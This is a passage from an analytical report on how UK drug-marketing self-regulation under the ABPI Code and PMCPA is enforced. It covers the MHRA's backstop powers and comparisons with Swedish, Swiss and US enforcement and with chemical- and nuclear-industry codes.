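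It is also unclear how much the suspensions themselves contributed. The PMCPA can audit a company that is still a member, and the ABPI Board had this done at Wyeth over a programme for switching patients to one of its drugs. By early 2006 Wyeth had made progress between its first and second audits without being suspended. The comparison is rough, because Wyeth's offence was much less serious than Astellas's. Still, inspectors who return every few months and read a company's files seem more likely to change how it works than losing a committee seat.

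One weakness of audits is that they take place when a company is on its best behaviour. When the PMCPA's auditors finally found real progress at Astellas in April 2018, the company was still producing little promotional material. The Appeal Board warned that the true test would come when it returned to normal levels of activity. The ABPI Board had the same worry about Novo Nordisk in 2024. Close scrutiny also didn't stop Astellas from making basic mistakes. In 2017, while it was suspended and due another audit, it failed to tell an agency to withdraw an old enzalutamide advertisement. The Panel found this incomprehensible and ruled a breach of Clause 2 (the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/2958/5/17*). Astellas did report that breach itself, which it might not have done a few years earlier.

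The evidence therefore supports the criticism that suspension came late and did companies little harm better than the criticism that it changed nothing. Astellas and Novo Nordisk, which both went through years of audits, seem to have improved, but the PMCPA's auditors and the ABPI Board certified the improvement, and the ABPI had an interest in showing that its own remedy worked. The evidence that suspension changed Abbott and Roche is weaker. Abbott said that the staff responsible had left before the investigation, and Roche stopped supplying slimming clinics directly after the MHRA became involved, well before its suspension.

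These are also the companies that the ABPI punished most severely, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary breach, which brings no audit or threat of expulsion. We also can't tell from these cases how many other companies the suspensions deterred, because nobody records the campaigns that companies cancel for fear of punishment. But the PMCPA closed the main Astellas case in May 2019, after three corrective statements, two years of suspension and six rounds of audits, and this didn't deter Novo Nordisk, which signed its contract with the training company nine months later.

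## How the state regulator has used its powers behind the code

The MHRA can prosecute a company that misleads doctors about a medicine, and a court could impose far heavier penalties than the PMCPA can. But the MHRA leaves most complaints about drug companies to the PMCPA, so the MHRA's powers strengthen the Code only if companies believe it would use them.

### What the law allows

Part 14 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* overlaps heavily with the ABPI Code. Companies may not mislead, exaggerate what a medicine does, advertise it before it has a licence, or depart from the official summary of its uses and risks. Any gifts to prescribers must be inexpensive and relevant to the prescriber's work. A doctor who asks for or accepts an illegal gift also commits an offence, whereas the PMCPA has no power over doctors.

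The maximum penalty for most of these offences is a fine and two years in prison. The fine can be unlimited, according to the law firm CMS's *Medicinal products*, and senior managers can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect. In Becker's terms, a court could set a penalty larger than the profit from any campaign. But the MHRA would first have to prove its case to the criminal standard, which is much higher than the balance of probabilities that the PMCPA uses.

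The MHRA, acting for health ministers, can also do a good deal without prosecuting anyone:

1. It can order a company to submit its advertisements for a medicine before using them (vetting), for up to 12 months at a time.
2. If it thinks an advertisement is illegal, it can give the company 21 days to respond and order it to stop using the advertisement in the meantime.
3. If the response doesn't change its mind, it can ban the advertisement.
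4. It can then make the company publish the reasons for the ban and a corrective statement.
5. It can ask a court for an injunction.

In injunction proceedings, the MHRA doesn't have to show that the advertisement harmed anyone or that the company was careless. The court can require the company to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't. Ignoring a ban is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. But the MHRA itself can't fine a company.

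### Letting the industry go first

The PMCPA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the ABPI and the MHRA, dated 3 November 2005, makes self-regulation the first means of dealing with complaints. The MHRA routinely declines to investigate a case that a self-regulatory body is already investigating. It can still act if there are serious public health concerns or "if self regulation fails". The PMCPA has a similar memorandum with the Serious Fraud Office for breaches of the Code that may also be bribery.

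Under the 2012 regulations, ministers can refer many kinds of complaint to a self-regulatory body if the complainant agrees. They must consider the complaint themselves if they think that body has failed to deal with it adequately within a reasonable time.

In September 2023 someone used a freedom-of-information request (23/726) to ask the MHRA how it decides that self-regulation has failed, and how long it thinks the PMCPA should take to handle a complaint. They pointed out that the PMCPA was taking more than a year. The MHRA (2023) replied that "fails" in the memorandum refers to a company that doesn't uphold high standards. It had no criteria for recognising such a failure and decided case by case. It also had no criteria for judging whether self-regulation of the whole industry was failing, and no recorded view on how long a complaint should reasonably take.

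Some discretion is sensible, since companies could use a published threshold to work out how far they could break the rules without facing action. The MHRA's guidance also gives examples of when it may take formal action, such as a serious risk to public health, a persistent offender or an uncooperative company. But the MHRA has a duty to take back complaints it has referred to the PMCPA if the PMCPA takes unreasonably long over them. Without a benchmark for unreasonable delay, neither companies nor complainants can tell when that duty applies.

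In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, an industry that abuses self-regulation should expect to lose it. The MHRA's interpretation of "fails" does not cover this, and the agency has no stated test for when it would happen. Ministers could still tighten the law, and since 2021 they have been able to change the advertising rules with Parliament's approval, without a new Act. In early 2022, though, the MHRA was planning to work with the industry to simplify the information that advertisements to prescribers must contain.

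The MHRA also planned to review the memorandum in 2022. In 2026 the PMCPA still said on its website that an update would come "shortly".

### How often the MHRA acts

The figures in this table come from two MHRA reports, *Delivering High Standards in Medicines Advertising Regulation 2020* (2021) and *Delivering High Standards in Medicines Advertising Regulation* (2022).

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
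|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 158 | 213 | 227 | 144 |
| Investigations opened | 157 | 207 | 81 | 53 |
| Advertisements withdrawn or changed | 70 | 68 | 45 | 49 |
| Corrective statements ordered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Products whose advertising it vetted | 37 | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Products vetted because of an earlier breach | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

These complaints were typically about clinics and online pharmacies that advertised botulinum toxin and other prescription medicines to the public, and most had little to do with drug companies. Investigations fell after 2019 mainly because the MHRA began passing many such complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority, the self-regulatory body for advertising in general.

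In 2020 the MHRA upheld one complaint against a company that held the licence for a prescription medicine, and in 2021 it upheld two. The PMCPA found a breach in 84 cases from complaints received in 2020 and 82 from 2021. The MHRA attributes its low numbers partly to the preference for handling such cases under self-regulation, so they are almost no evidence of how well companies behave. In a reply, the MHRA (2024) confirmed that it had made no advertising rulings against Pfizer in the previous five years, which is equally weak evidence of Pfizer's conduct.

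The MHRA settled every complaint in 2020 and 2021 by voluntary agreement, without needing its formal procedures. According to RAPS's *UK drug advertising complaints increase*, the only corrective statement in the four years concerned Colonis Pharma, which had sent health professionals a letter promoting melatonin for unlicensed uses.

The MHRA used to order corrections more often. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2004) lists 297 advertisements in breach from 2001 to 2003 and 13 corrective statements, 11 of them in 2003. That is about one correction for every 23 advertisements in breach, compared with one for 232 from 2018 to 2021. The later cases may have included more clinics' websites, where a correction would do less good than one sent to doctors who had read a misleading claim. The MHRA's use of compulsory vetting after a breach changed much less, from nine cases in 2001 to 2003 to nine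 products in 2018 to 2021.

The report on 2021 seems to be the last of its kind, so there are no comparable totals for later years. The MHRA has continued to publish individual decisions. Its *Advertising investigations* (2023) lists one from January 2023 on Hims UK's promotion of hair-loss treatments.

### Prosecutions

In December 1986 a court convicted the drug company Roussel Laboratories and a doctor, C. S. Good, of advertising offences. A minister's answer in Hansard (1987) lists this as one of four prosecutions over medicines advertising since 1980, and the only one of a drug company. Both defendants were appealing when the answer was given. It doesn't mention whether Roussel was bound by the ABPI Code.

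No later prosecution of a drug company for its advertising has come to light, but the records have large gaps. The MHRA referred three advertising cases for enforcement action between 2001 and 2003, but the parliamentary answer that mentions them doesn't give the outcomes. The MHRA said, in a reply about the separate offence of withholding information, that its criminal case database went back only to 2011 and that it hadn't kept closed cases from older systems.

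The missing records make it impossible to be sure that the MHRA has never prosecuted a company bound by the Code. But they may not matter much for deterrence, because a prosecution can't deter other companies if they have never heard of it.

### The 2005 inquiry

In April 2005 a committee of MPs published *The Influence of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (House of Commons Health Committee, 2005), the first major parliamentary inquiry into the drug industry for almost a century. The committee concluded that self-regulation wasn't working satisfactorily. It was just as critical of the MHRA, which it thought was too close to the industry and too trusting of it.

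One of its examples was the contraceptive pill Yasmin, which Schering Health Care launched in April 2002 as "the pill for well-being". The Medicines Control Agency, which later became part of the MHRA, vetted the advertisement and told Schering in June that its claims were acceptable. In August an independent journal, the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, called the slogan unjustified and misleading, and Schering threatened to sue it. The PMCPA ruled against Schering in September and, after an appeal, confirmed 11 breaches in November. The agency did not change its position until December. Schering's correction appeared in February 2003, about ten months after the launch.

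The consumer group Which? gave this account as evidence that the whole system was inadequate. But it also counts in the PMCPA's favour, because the industry's own adjudicators were quicker and stricter than the state. In a similar case in 2021, the PMCPA's Panel criticised Daiichi Sankyo advertising that the MHRA had vetted the year before. The Panel thought that some claims about two cholesterol drugs, read on their own, implied that patients could add the drugs to any cholesterol treatment, although they were unsafe with high doses of one common statin. Two cases can't show that the PMCPA is generally stricter, but they are a reason not to assume that a state regulator would be.

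The Committee wanted the MHRA to vet all promotional material for new drugs and to require a correction after every breach. The scheme that limited companies' profits from the NHS gave them an allowance for promotion, and the Committee also proposed cutting that allowance for companies in breach.

In its *Government Response to the Health Committee's Report*, the UK Government (2005) said there was "no indication that the measures currently in place are not effective", but it still agreed to the vetting. It also promised annual reports and the memorandum with the PMCPA, but rejected automatic corrections as disproportionate. It agreed with the idea of cutting the allowance and said it would raise this with the ABPI. Such a cut could have tied the penalty for a breach to a company's NHS sales, which the PMCPA's charges don't do.

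### What vetting achieves

The government expected the new policy to cover about 20 new products a year. The MHRA had vetted 30 products of all kinds in the previous financial year, and had to make time for the new work by changing its priorities, without extra staff. In early 2004, four of its staff worked mainly on regulating advertising.

The MHRA does less vetting than the Committee had asked for. Vetting usually starts before a medicine gets its licence and lasts about two months. The company submits its main launch materials, and the MHRA aims to comment within five working days. Once the MHRA is satisfied with the quality, it stops vetting, and the company produces later advertisements without this check.

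The MHRA later relaxed its vetting slightly, but the vetting still covers every new active substance. In 2020 the MHRA cut the average number of items it reviewed per product from 11 to six, to concentrate on the earliest ones. The average rose to nine in 2021.

In both years, nearly 10% of the items needed such substantial changes that the MHRA asked to see them again. This is one of the few figures on British drug advertising that doesn't depend on complaints. It isn't a breach rate, because the items were drafts and launch material isn't typical of all promotion. But companies knew that the regulator would read every one of these items, so material that nobody outside the company checks could easily be worse.

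### Companies that leave or get suspended

Under the memorandum, the MHRA takes over future complaints about any company that rejects the PMCPA's jurisdiction or that the ABPI expels.

A few companies have left the complaints system. The MHRA reported in 2021 and 2022 that it was monitoring their advertising and had encouraged them to rejoin, and that they all still followed the Code in other respects. It also planned periodic checks on companies that had never joined. It didn't name any of the companies and said only that they had stayed out for "various reasons".

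A company that leaves the PMCPA's scheme won't necessarily be treated more harshly. The memorandum describes the PMCPA's sanctions as "broadly similar" to those the MHRA routinely uses. For an ordinary breach, the MHRA would probably ask the company to withdraw or change the advertisement and then publish a short summary. The company wouldn't have to pay an administrative charge, sign an undertaking or face a detailed case report. It would also no longer be bound by the parts of the Code that go beyond the law.

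However, the MHRA may be faster than the PMCPA, and that could cost a company far more than the PMCPA's small charges, even without a fine. In 2005 the government said that the MHRA took six weeks on average to deal with outside complaints. Suppose someone complains about the invented leaflet, which brings in an extra £50,000 a month, on its first day. If the MHRA stopped the leaflet after six weeks, the company would keep about £69,000. If the company carried on until the PMCPA ruled a year later, it would keep £582,500 after paying a typical charge of £17,500.

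The MHRA was in contact with Roche over the slimming clinics, but it isn't clear what else it did about the four suspended companies. Its 2023 reply on when self-regulation fails doesn't mention Abbott, Astellas or Novo Nordisk, and its reports for 2020 and 2021 cover years when none of them was suspended. It may still have acted. It says it considers published case reports about serious breaches and may then check a company's compliance processes or materials. It also monitors cases in which the PMCPA orders an audit, and passes information to its own drug safety inspectors.

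The MHRA has acted on a PMCPA ruling at least once. After the PMCPA upheld a complaint against Britannia Pharmaceuticals, the MHRA vetted all of the company's proposals for advisory boards in 2021. This is how a statutory backstop should work, because the state added a restriction aimed at the misconduct the industry's adjudicators had found.

### Does the threat work, or does nobody expect it?

Defenders of the system can argue that the MHRA rarely needs its formal powers because companies know it has them. Roche's behaviour supports this, since it cancelled the rest of its payment to the slimming clinics' owner when the MHRA contacted it. But Roche may have feared an investigation into illegal supply more than one into advertising.

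The aftermath of the 2005 inquiry is also evidence that outside pressure works. When the Committee took evidence, the ABPI hadn't suspended a company since 1993. It suspended Abbott from January 2006, nine months after the Committee reported, and Roche in 2008. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Second Report* says the ABPI also strengthened its Code after the inquiry. This fits the theory that industries discipline themselves to avoid legislation, and the inquiry's date didn't depend on the Code's own history. But Abbott's misconduct came to light only in mid-2005, so the timing could be a coincidence. The pressure also came from Parliament rather than from any sign that the MHRA was about to prosecute.

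The voluntary agreements in 2020 and 2021 are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the advertisers were clinics and pharmacies, and the MHRA usually asked them only to change or remove an advertisement, which is easy to agree to even without fearing prosecution.

The main reason to doubt the threat of MHRA action is the number of repeat offenders. The MHRA gives persistent offending as an example of when it may take formal action, and 16 companies have broken Clause 2 in four or more years. Yet the MHRA reported that, "pleasingly", earlier breaches had not led it to choose any products for vetting in 2020, although 25 cases from the previous year's complaints had involved breaches of Clause 2. Not every breach of the Code is illegal, and the MHRA may have thought that the PMCPA had dealt with these cases properly. But a company watching its rivals would have had little reason to expect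 the MHRA to step in.

The threat probably influences companies when the MHRA contacts them directly, and it may help keep them in the PMCPA's system. But there is little sign that it restrains companies that stay in the system and keep breaking the Code.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. For each Clause 2 case, the MHRA could publish whether it contacted the company, what it asked for and what the company did. The lack of prosecutions would look like success if quiet warnings usually led to real changes, but like neglect if the MHRA usually did nothing.

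The MHRA could also compare the launch material it vets with a random sample of later advertisements for the same drugs. If companies fear the regulator all the time, their standards should hold after vetting ends. The MHRA believes they do hold, because it sees few complaints about drugs whose launch material it vetted, but complaints are a poor measure of misconduct.

The MHRA could test this more directly by announcing that any company with three Clause 2 breaches in five years would face compulsory vetting and a formal investigation. The announcement should change very little if companies already expected such a response, so a sharp fall in breaches in random samples of advertising would probably mean they hadn't been taking the threat seriously before.

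## What comparisons with other countries and industries show

Nearly every drug company in the UK has accepted the ABPI Code, so there is no group of similar British companies outside it to compare them with. This is a common problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when a few companies dominate an industry, almost all of them tend to adopt a code at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what the code changed.

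There are two ways around this. Other countries police the same medicines, often sold by the same companies, in different ways. Only some American chemical companies joined the Responsible Care code, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

### Sweden: an enforcer that reads the advertisements

Sweden's drug industry also enforces its own marketing code on the state's behalf, but companies there have to send in copies of their printed promotion, mailings, online advertisements and films, and a doctor appointed by the trade association checks them. According to Zetterqvist and colleagues, this monitoring led to 430 cases from 2004 to 2012, or 47% of all Swedish complaints. The PMCPA's monitoring led to two cases, or 0.2% of UK complaints.

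The Swedish monitoring found serious problems as well as trivial mistakes. It started 44 of the 101 cases that the Swedish adjudicators treated as serious. None of the 100 serious British cases began with monitoring.

Sweden found 536 cases in breach over the nine years and the UK found 597. The researchers' figures imply that Swedish drug sales were about a fifth as large as British ones, so Sweden found roughly four times as many per euro of sales. The comparison is rough, partly because the Swedish code also covers medicines sold without a prescription. Companies could also have behaved worse in Sweden, but many of them were the same multinationals that operated in the UK, so the simpler explanation is that Sweden looked harder for breaches.

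The Swedish state was also more involved. Its medicines regulator made 99 complaints to the industry's adjudicators over the nine years, while the MHRA made seven to the PMCPA.

The British system did better than the Swedish one at finding misconduct that can't be seen in an advertisement. Current and former employees made 45 complaints to the PMCPA and none to the Swedish bodies. Doctors, other health professionals and members of the public also complained far more often in the UK. Hospitality, gifts and payments to health professionals featured in many of the serious British cases but in none of the serious Swedish ones.

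Swedish companies may have entertained doctors more modestly, but Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest another explanation. The PMCPA keeps complainants' names confidential and the Swedish bodies generally don't, which would deter employees who fear losing their jobs. An examiner who reads advertisements, as in Sweden, would probably have missed Abbott's trips to the greyhound track and Astellas's reasons for inviting doctors to Milan. Reading advertisements and protecting informants uncover different kinds of misconduct, so neither can replace the other.

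### Did Swedish monitoring make advertising honest?

The Swedish evidence is discouraging about whether catching more breaches deters them. Zetterqvist and Mulinari (2013), in *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, collected every antidepressant advertisement in the country's leading medical journal from 1994 to 2003 and matched them to the industry's own rulings. Of the 722 advertisements, 247 (34%) broke the code.

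The British statistics can't provide this kind of figure, because it requires a known total. A count of cases can hide how many advertisements were printed. The adjudicators had upheld only 23 cases about these advertisements, so each one corresponded to about eleven printed advertisements.

The true share was probably higher than 34%, because the study counted an advertisement as a breach only if the adjudicators had ruled against it. In the trials that companies submitted for approval, an average of 48% of patients responded to the antidepressant and 32% to a placebo. Zetterqvist and Mulinari therefore treated any claim that 70% or more of patients responded as misleading. The adjudicators repeatedly let such claims pass, so an examiner who reads everything can still be too lenient.

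On average, 15 weeks passed between the first printing of a misleading claim and the ruling against it. In a quarter of cases, the delay was at least 47 weeks. The fines totalled about €108,000 over ten years, which added 11% to the cost of buying the offending advertisements. For a full-page colour advertisement, which cost about €3,100 in 1997, the increase was roughly €340, which would hardly matter to a company that expected the advertisement to sell any antidepressants.

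The 34% figure is more than twenty years old, and it may not apply to Swedish drug advertising in general, because antidepressants were among the most heavily promoted drugs of the period. But it is strong evidence that monitoring is not enough when rulings come late and fines are small.

Repeated rulings didn't always stop violations either. In Sweden, Bayer kept advertising its impotence drug Levitra with claims about how quickly it worked, even after three rulings against such claims.

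### How much other European enforcers find

Mulinari and colleagues compared 30 European self-regulatory bodies and found the British one better than most at identifying potential breaches. They also concluded that Europe probably has a serious problem with undetected or unreported misconduct. More recent figures also suggest this. The European trade federation collects yearly reports from its national members, and the table shows what some of them recorded for 2024 (EFPIA, 2025).

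| Country | Cases or complaints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 100 | 91 corrected or admitted |
| Sweden | 68 | 34 in breach |
| Germany | 12 | 2 in breach |
| Italy | 4 | 1 reprimand |
| Norway | 4 | 3 in breach |
| Spain | 3 | All settled by mediation |
| Austria | 1 | 1 in breach |
| Croatia | 1 | 1 in breach |
| Belgium, Czech Republic, Ireland, Poland, Slovenia | 0 | None |

The PMCPA decided 119 cases from complaints received in 2024 and found a breach in 69. Germany's enforcer found a breach in two, although Germany has a larger population than the UK. German companies may take more of their disputes to court, but better conduct alone is unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold difference.

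The enforcers in Switzerland and Sweden, which stand out among the smaller countries, both collect promotional material. Swiss companies submitted 13,460 items in 2024. Rivals reported 29 of the 100 Swiss cases and one company reported itself, so most of the rest presumably came from the enforcer's own checks. In Sweden, monitoring accounted for 62.5% of cases, an even larger share than in 2004 to 2012. Norway's enforcer also keeps an archive of advertising material, and its secretariat brought three of the country's four cases.

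In Belgium, an independent bureau checks every month what companies have sent to health professionals about five randomly chosen medicines. This is close to the random sample that would show how much British promotion breaks the Code. Yet the Belgian trade association recorded no violations in 2024, and it releases the bureau's annual report only on request. The bureau might be settling problems informally, or companies might be writing more carefully because they know about the checks. Outsiders can't tell which, so random checks are of limited use as evidence unless the enforcer publishes the results.

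A system that waits for rivals to complain can also fail when the rivals settle with each other. In December 2024 Novo Nordisk's Greek subsidiary complained about the promotion of Mounjaro, a competing drug from Eli Lilly. Lilly's Greek affiliate responded by complaining that Novo Nordisk was promoting Ozempic to the public and for unapproved uses. In April 2025 the two companies settled and withdrew both complaints. If either accusation was true, the settlement protected the company that had misled people, and doctors and patients learned nothing from it.

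The Swiss enforcer is also much faster. It took an average of 6.7 days to deal with a case in 2024, whereas the PMCPA took a year. The invented leaflet earns an extra £50,000 a month, so the company would keep about £11,000 if it had to withdraw the leaflet after 6.7 days, and £600,000 if it had to do so after a year.

Swiss cases are simpler, though. About half involved a missing note telling doctors they could ask for the references, and the enforcer classified none as a potential danger to health. It acts mainly as a mediator, and companies accepted its view every time. The PMCPA couldn't have handled Astellas's lies in a week. But many ordinary British cases are about the wording of an advertisement, and the Swiss figures are evidence that an enforcer can settle such disputes before the campaign ends.

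### American prosecutors and much larger penalties

In the United States the federal government polices drug promotion directly. Besides the FDA's letters, companies can face suits from the Department of Justice under the False Claims Act for causing the government to pay money it shouldn't have, such as the cost of prescriptions that resulted from illegal promotion. The department recovered nearly $10.5 billion in suits brought by whistleblowers between January 2009 and September 2012, according to Zetterqvist and colleagues.

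That was about 0.8% of American prescription drug sales, around 160 times the share that British companies paid in PMCPA charges and related costs over roughly the same period. If American companies spent 9% of their sales on promotion, the recoveries came to about $89 for every $1,000 of promotion. The British equivalent was 57p for every £1,000. Some of the American recoveries may have been unrelated to marketing, since the Act covers other kinds of fraud, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

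These figures are more than a decade old and are weak evidence about American enforcement today. They still show that a state can impose larger penalties than any trade association has tried to impose.

It is much less clear that the penalties changed how companies behaved. Some commentators warned that the penalties could cripple the industry. Others thought them too small, because share prices suffered no lasting damage and illegal promotion remained profitable. Neither argument rests on a measure of conduct. The total recovered, like the PMCPA's breach rate, can rise without any change in companies' behaviour. A good test would follow the promotion of similar drugs before and after a settlement, and compare companies that had settled with those that hadn't.

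The American system has a clear advantage in detection because it pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest that the lack of such rewards is one reason Europe has had so few big marketing scandals. The PMCPA offers a British whistleblower, like the employee Roche dismissed, confidentiality but no money, while an American whistleblower may receive enough to make up for a lost career.

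Rewards could encourage weak claims or lead employees to wait for the damage to grow before reporting it. But they also give insiders a reason to take the risk of speaking up.

### Did the chemical industry's code reduce pollution?

Responsible Care offers a better test of whether a code changes behaviour, because American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners belong to the trade association. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. In 1990, the first full year of the code, 130 of the companies were members.

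They first weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, since a pound of the war gas phosgene is not comparable to a pound of methanol. For each line of business and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. They scored each plant by

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

so a plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. They combined the scores of each company's plants and tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members'.

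The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but most of the speed-up in reductions came from companies outside the code. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. Without a comparison group, a trade association could easily have presented the total fall in emissions as proof that its code worked.

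Relative to their peers, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, and was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So their study is good evidence that the code didn't speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

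Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise two further problems. King and Lenox estimated some plants' size from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently. For a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth, a company might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. More importantly, companies choose whether to join. The code will look worse than it is if the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution join for the good publicity, and better if companies that were going to clean up anyway join.

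To solve this, they looked for things that would make a company more likely to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join Responsible Care, but it shouldn't directly change what Dow emits in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner, the code would be a likely reason. This technique, known as instrumental variables, fails if the reason for joining affects pollution in some other way, for example if Dow developed cleaner equipment for New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana too.

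An earlier version of the analysis covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. A simple comparison suggested that membership was associated with about 20% more air pollution per employee, but most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for which companies had joined. The remaining effect was somewhere between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, so the code reduced pollution by very little at best. The published version, which covered 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when pollution across all plants was falling by 4% a year.

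The change from no clear effect to a large harmful one is a reason not to rely on the exact number. But neither version, nor the earlier study by King and Lenox, found that membership reduced pollution on average. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's first version also tested whether the code helped some kinds of plant. It seemed to help the dirtiest ones more, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. But it produced a statistically significant reduction in only about 1% of yearly observations of plants whose owners had joined.

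These results count against the view that shared values and peer pressure are enough without enforcement. They don't show that the ABPI Code fails as well, because Responsible Care, unlike the ABPI Code, had no outside checks in those years.

### The same code and industrial accidents

The evidence on accidents is more favourable to Responsible Care. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies and found that membership reduced accidents. The same two researchers had found that the code failed to reduce pollution over those years.

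A likely reason is that companies have more to lose from accidents than from routine emissions. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, destroy its equipment and stop production, and everyone knows where it happened. A company would want to prevent that even without a code, so it benefits from meetings where members explain how they avoid accidents. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and cutting them often costs money.

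If that is right, codes work best when they help companies do what is already in their interest. Misleading drug promotion looks more like pollution than an explosion, because the company gets the sales while patients and the NHS bear most of the harm.

Barnett and King found, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, that an accident at one chemical company harmed its rivals more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry created its self-regulatory body. Companies therefore had a reason to want a code.

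The public may have gained less. Rivals may have suffered less because the code was making their plants safer, but the code could also have improved the industry's reputation while its members polluted no less than anyone else. A trade association that judged its code by public trust might then conclude that the code was working when it had changed very little.

### Do outside auditors make a code work?

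The chemical industry adopted the obvious remedy of independent inspection. By the time the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research, the industry could say that it was replacing the old codes and adding third-party verification. According to a federal report cited in King's article for the Tuck School of Business, his work with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

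Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005, so researchers could test this remedy too. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible effect on average.

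Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. If accidents fell by 10% in both groups after 2005, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be zero. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

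This null result is surprising because independent checks are on almost every list of what makes a code effective, including King's. Certification may still have had some effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect, and some members may have tightened their procedures before 2005 because they knew the auditors were coming.

The content of the code may matter more. According to King and Lenox, the original Responsible Care codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet a requirement to reduce waste just by using less paper in its offices. An auditor could correctly certify that a company has the right procedures even if its plant pollutes as much as before.

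The PMCPA's audits of Astellas and Novo Nordisk seem to have led to real changes. Unlike routine certification, they followed serious breaches, and each company's readmission to the ABPI depended on them. Their results are compatible with the evidence on routine certificates if audits work when the auditor has a reason for suspicion and a bad report has consequences, since neither condition holds for a certificate that nearly every member gets.

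### When the state keeps watching

The nuclear industry's code is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his research to contrast the institute with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

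The institute had a state regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The MHRA's vetting of Britannia's advisory boards was a much milder example of a state regulator backing up self-regulation.

Nuclear power was an unusually easy case, though. The industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and all of them knew that another meltdown could end the industry. Every operator joined the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The institute's record fits the theory that a code needs a credible state behind it, but doesn't distinguish the effect of the state from that of the companies having so much to lose.

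Jodi Short and Michael Toffel provide a broader test in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept their commitments to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

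Threats and surveillance are different kinds of government pressure, but the theory that companies adopt codes to keep legislation away treats them as one. A company that signs a code under threat may only want to make the threat go away, and signing may be enough to do that, whereas a company that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep its promise. So threats may lead companies to adopt codes but do little to make them comply, unless somebody keeps checking.

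The Astellas case does not contradict this, although the company improved faster after the ABPI Board threatened to expel it. Astellas had signed up to the Code long before, and the threat was tied to what the next auditors would find, so it worked alongside surveillance rather than replacing it.

Like most research on inspections, Short and Toffel's study is weakened because regulators don't choose their targets at random. Its finding about poor compliers is also a reason to doubt that self-regulation can reform the worst companies, because their promises are the least reliable.

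### Which safeguard has the best support

Active monitoring has the strongest support as a way of finding breaches. Sweden and Switzerland both collect companies' material and find far more breaches than most European countries do. The evidence that monitoring also prevents breaches is weak, as the Swedish antidepressant advertisements showed.

State surveillance has the best evidence of making companies keep their promises, although that evidence comes from pollution and nuclear power, not drug marketing. Routine outside certification, which some of the most careful studies examined, did worst. The effect of large penalties is mostly untested. The United States has imposed them, but the amounts it recovered don't measure whether companies behaved better afterward.

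Detection, speed and penalties also depend on one another, which may explain some of the disagreement. Take the invented leaflet again, which would earn an extra £600,000 over a year. Suppose that an enforcer who catches it always stops it within a week, when the company has made about £11,500, and ignore any damage to the company's reputation. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, breaking the rules loses money on average only if

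penalty > £11,500 + £600,000 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | £5.4 million |
| 50% | £612,000 |
| 90% | £78,000 |
| 99% | £17,600 |

The penalty in the last row is almost exactly what a company pays today for losing a typical PMCPA case. Charges that small could deter a company that cares only about profit only if the enforcer caught nearly every breach within days. The PMCPA catches an unknown share of breaches and takes months to do so.

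Near-certain detection may be possible for printed and online advertising. If British companies produced as much material relative to their sales as Swedish ones did in 2012, they would submit about 13,000 items a year, slightly fewer than the Swiss enforcer received in 2024. Software could do some of the reading. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority already uses it to scan millions of online advertisements a year for likely breaches. Companies could still hold back their worst material, so the PMCPA would need a heavy penalty for failing to submit it.

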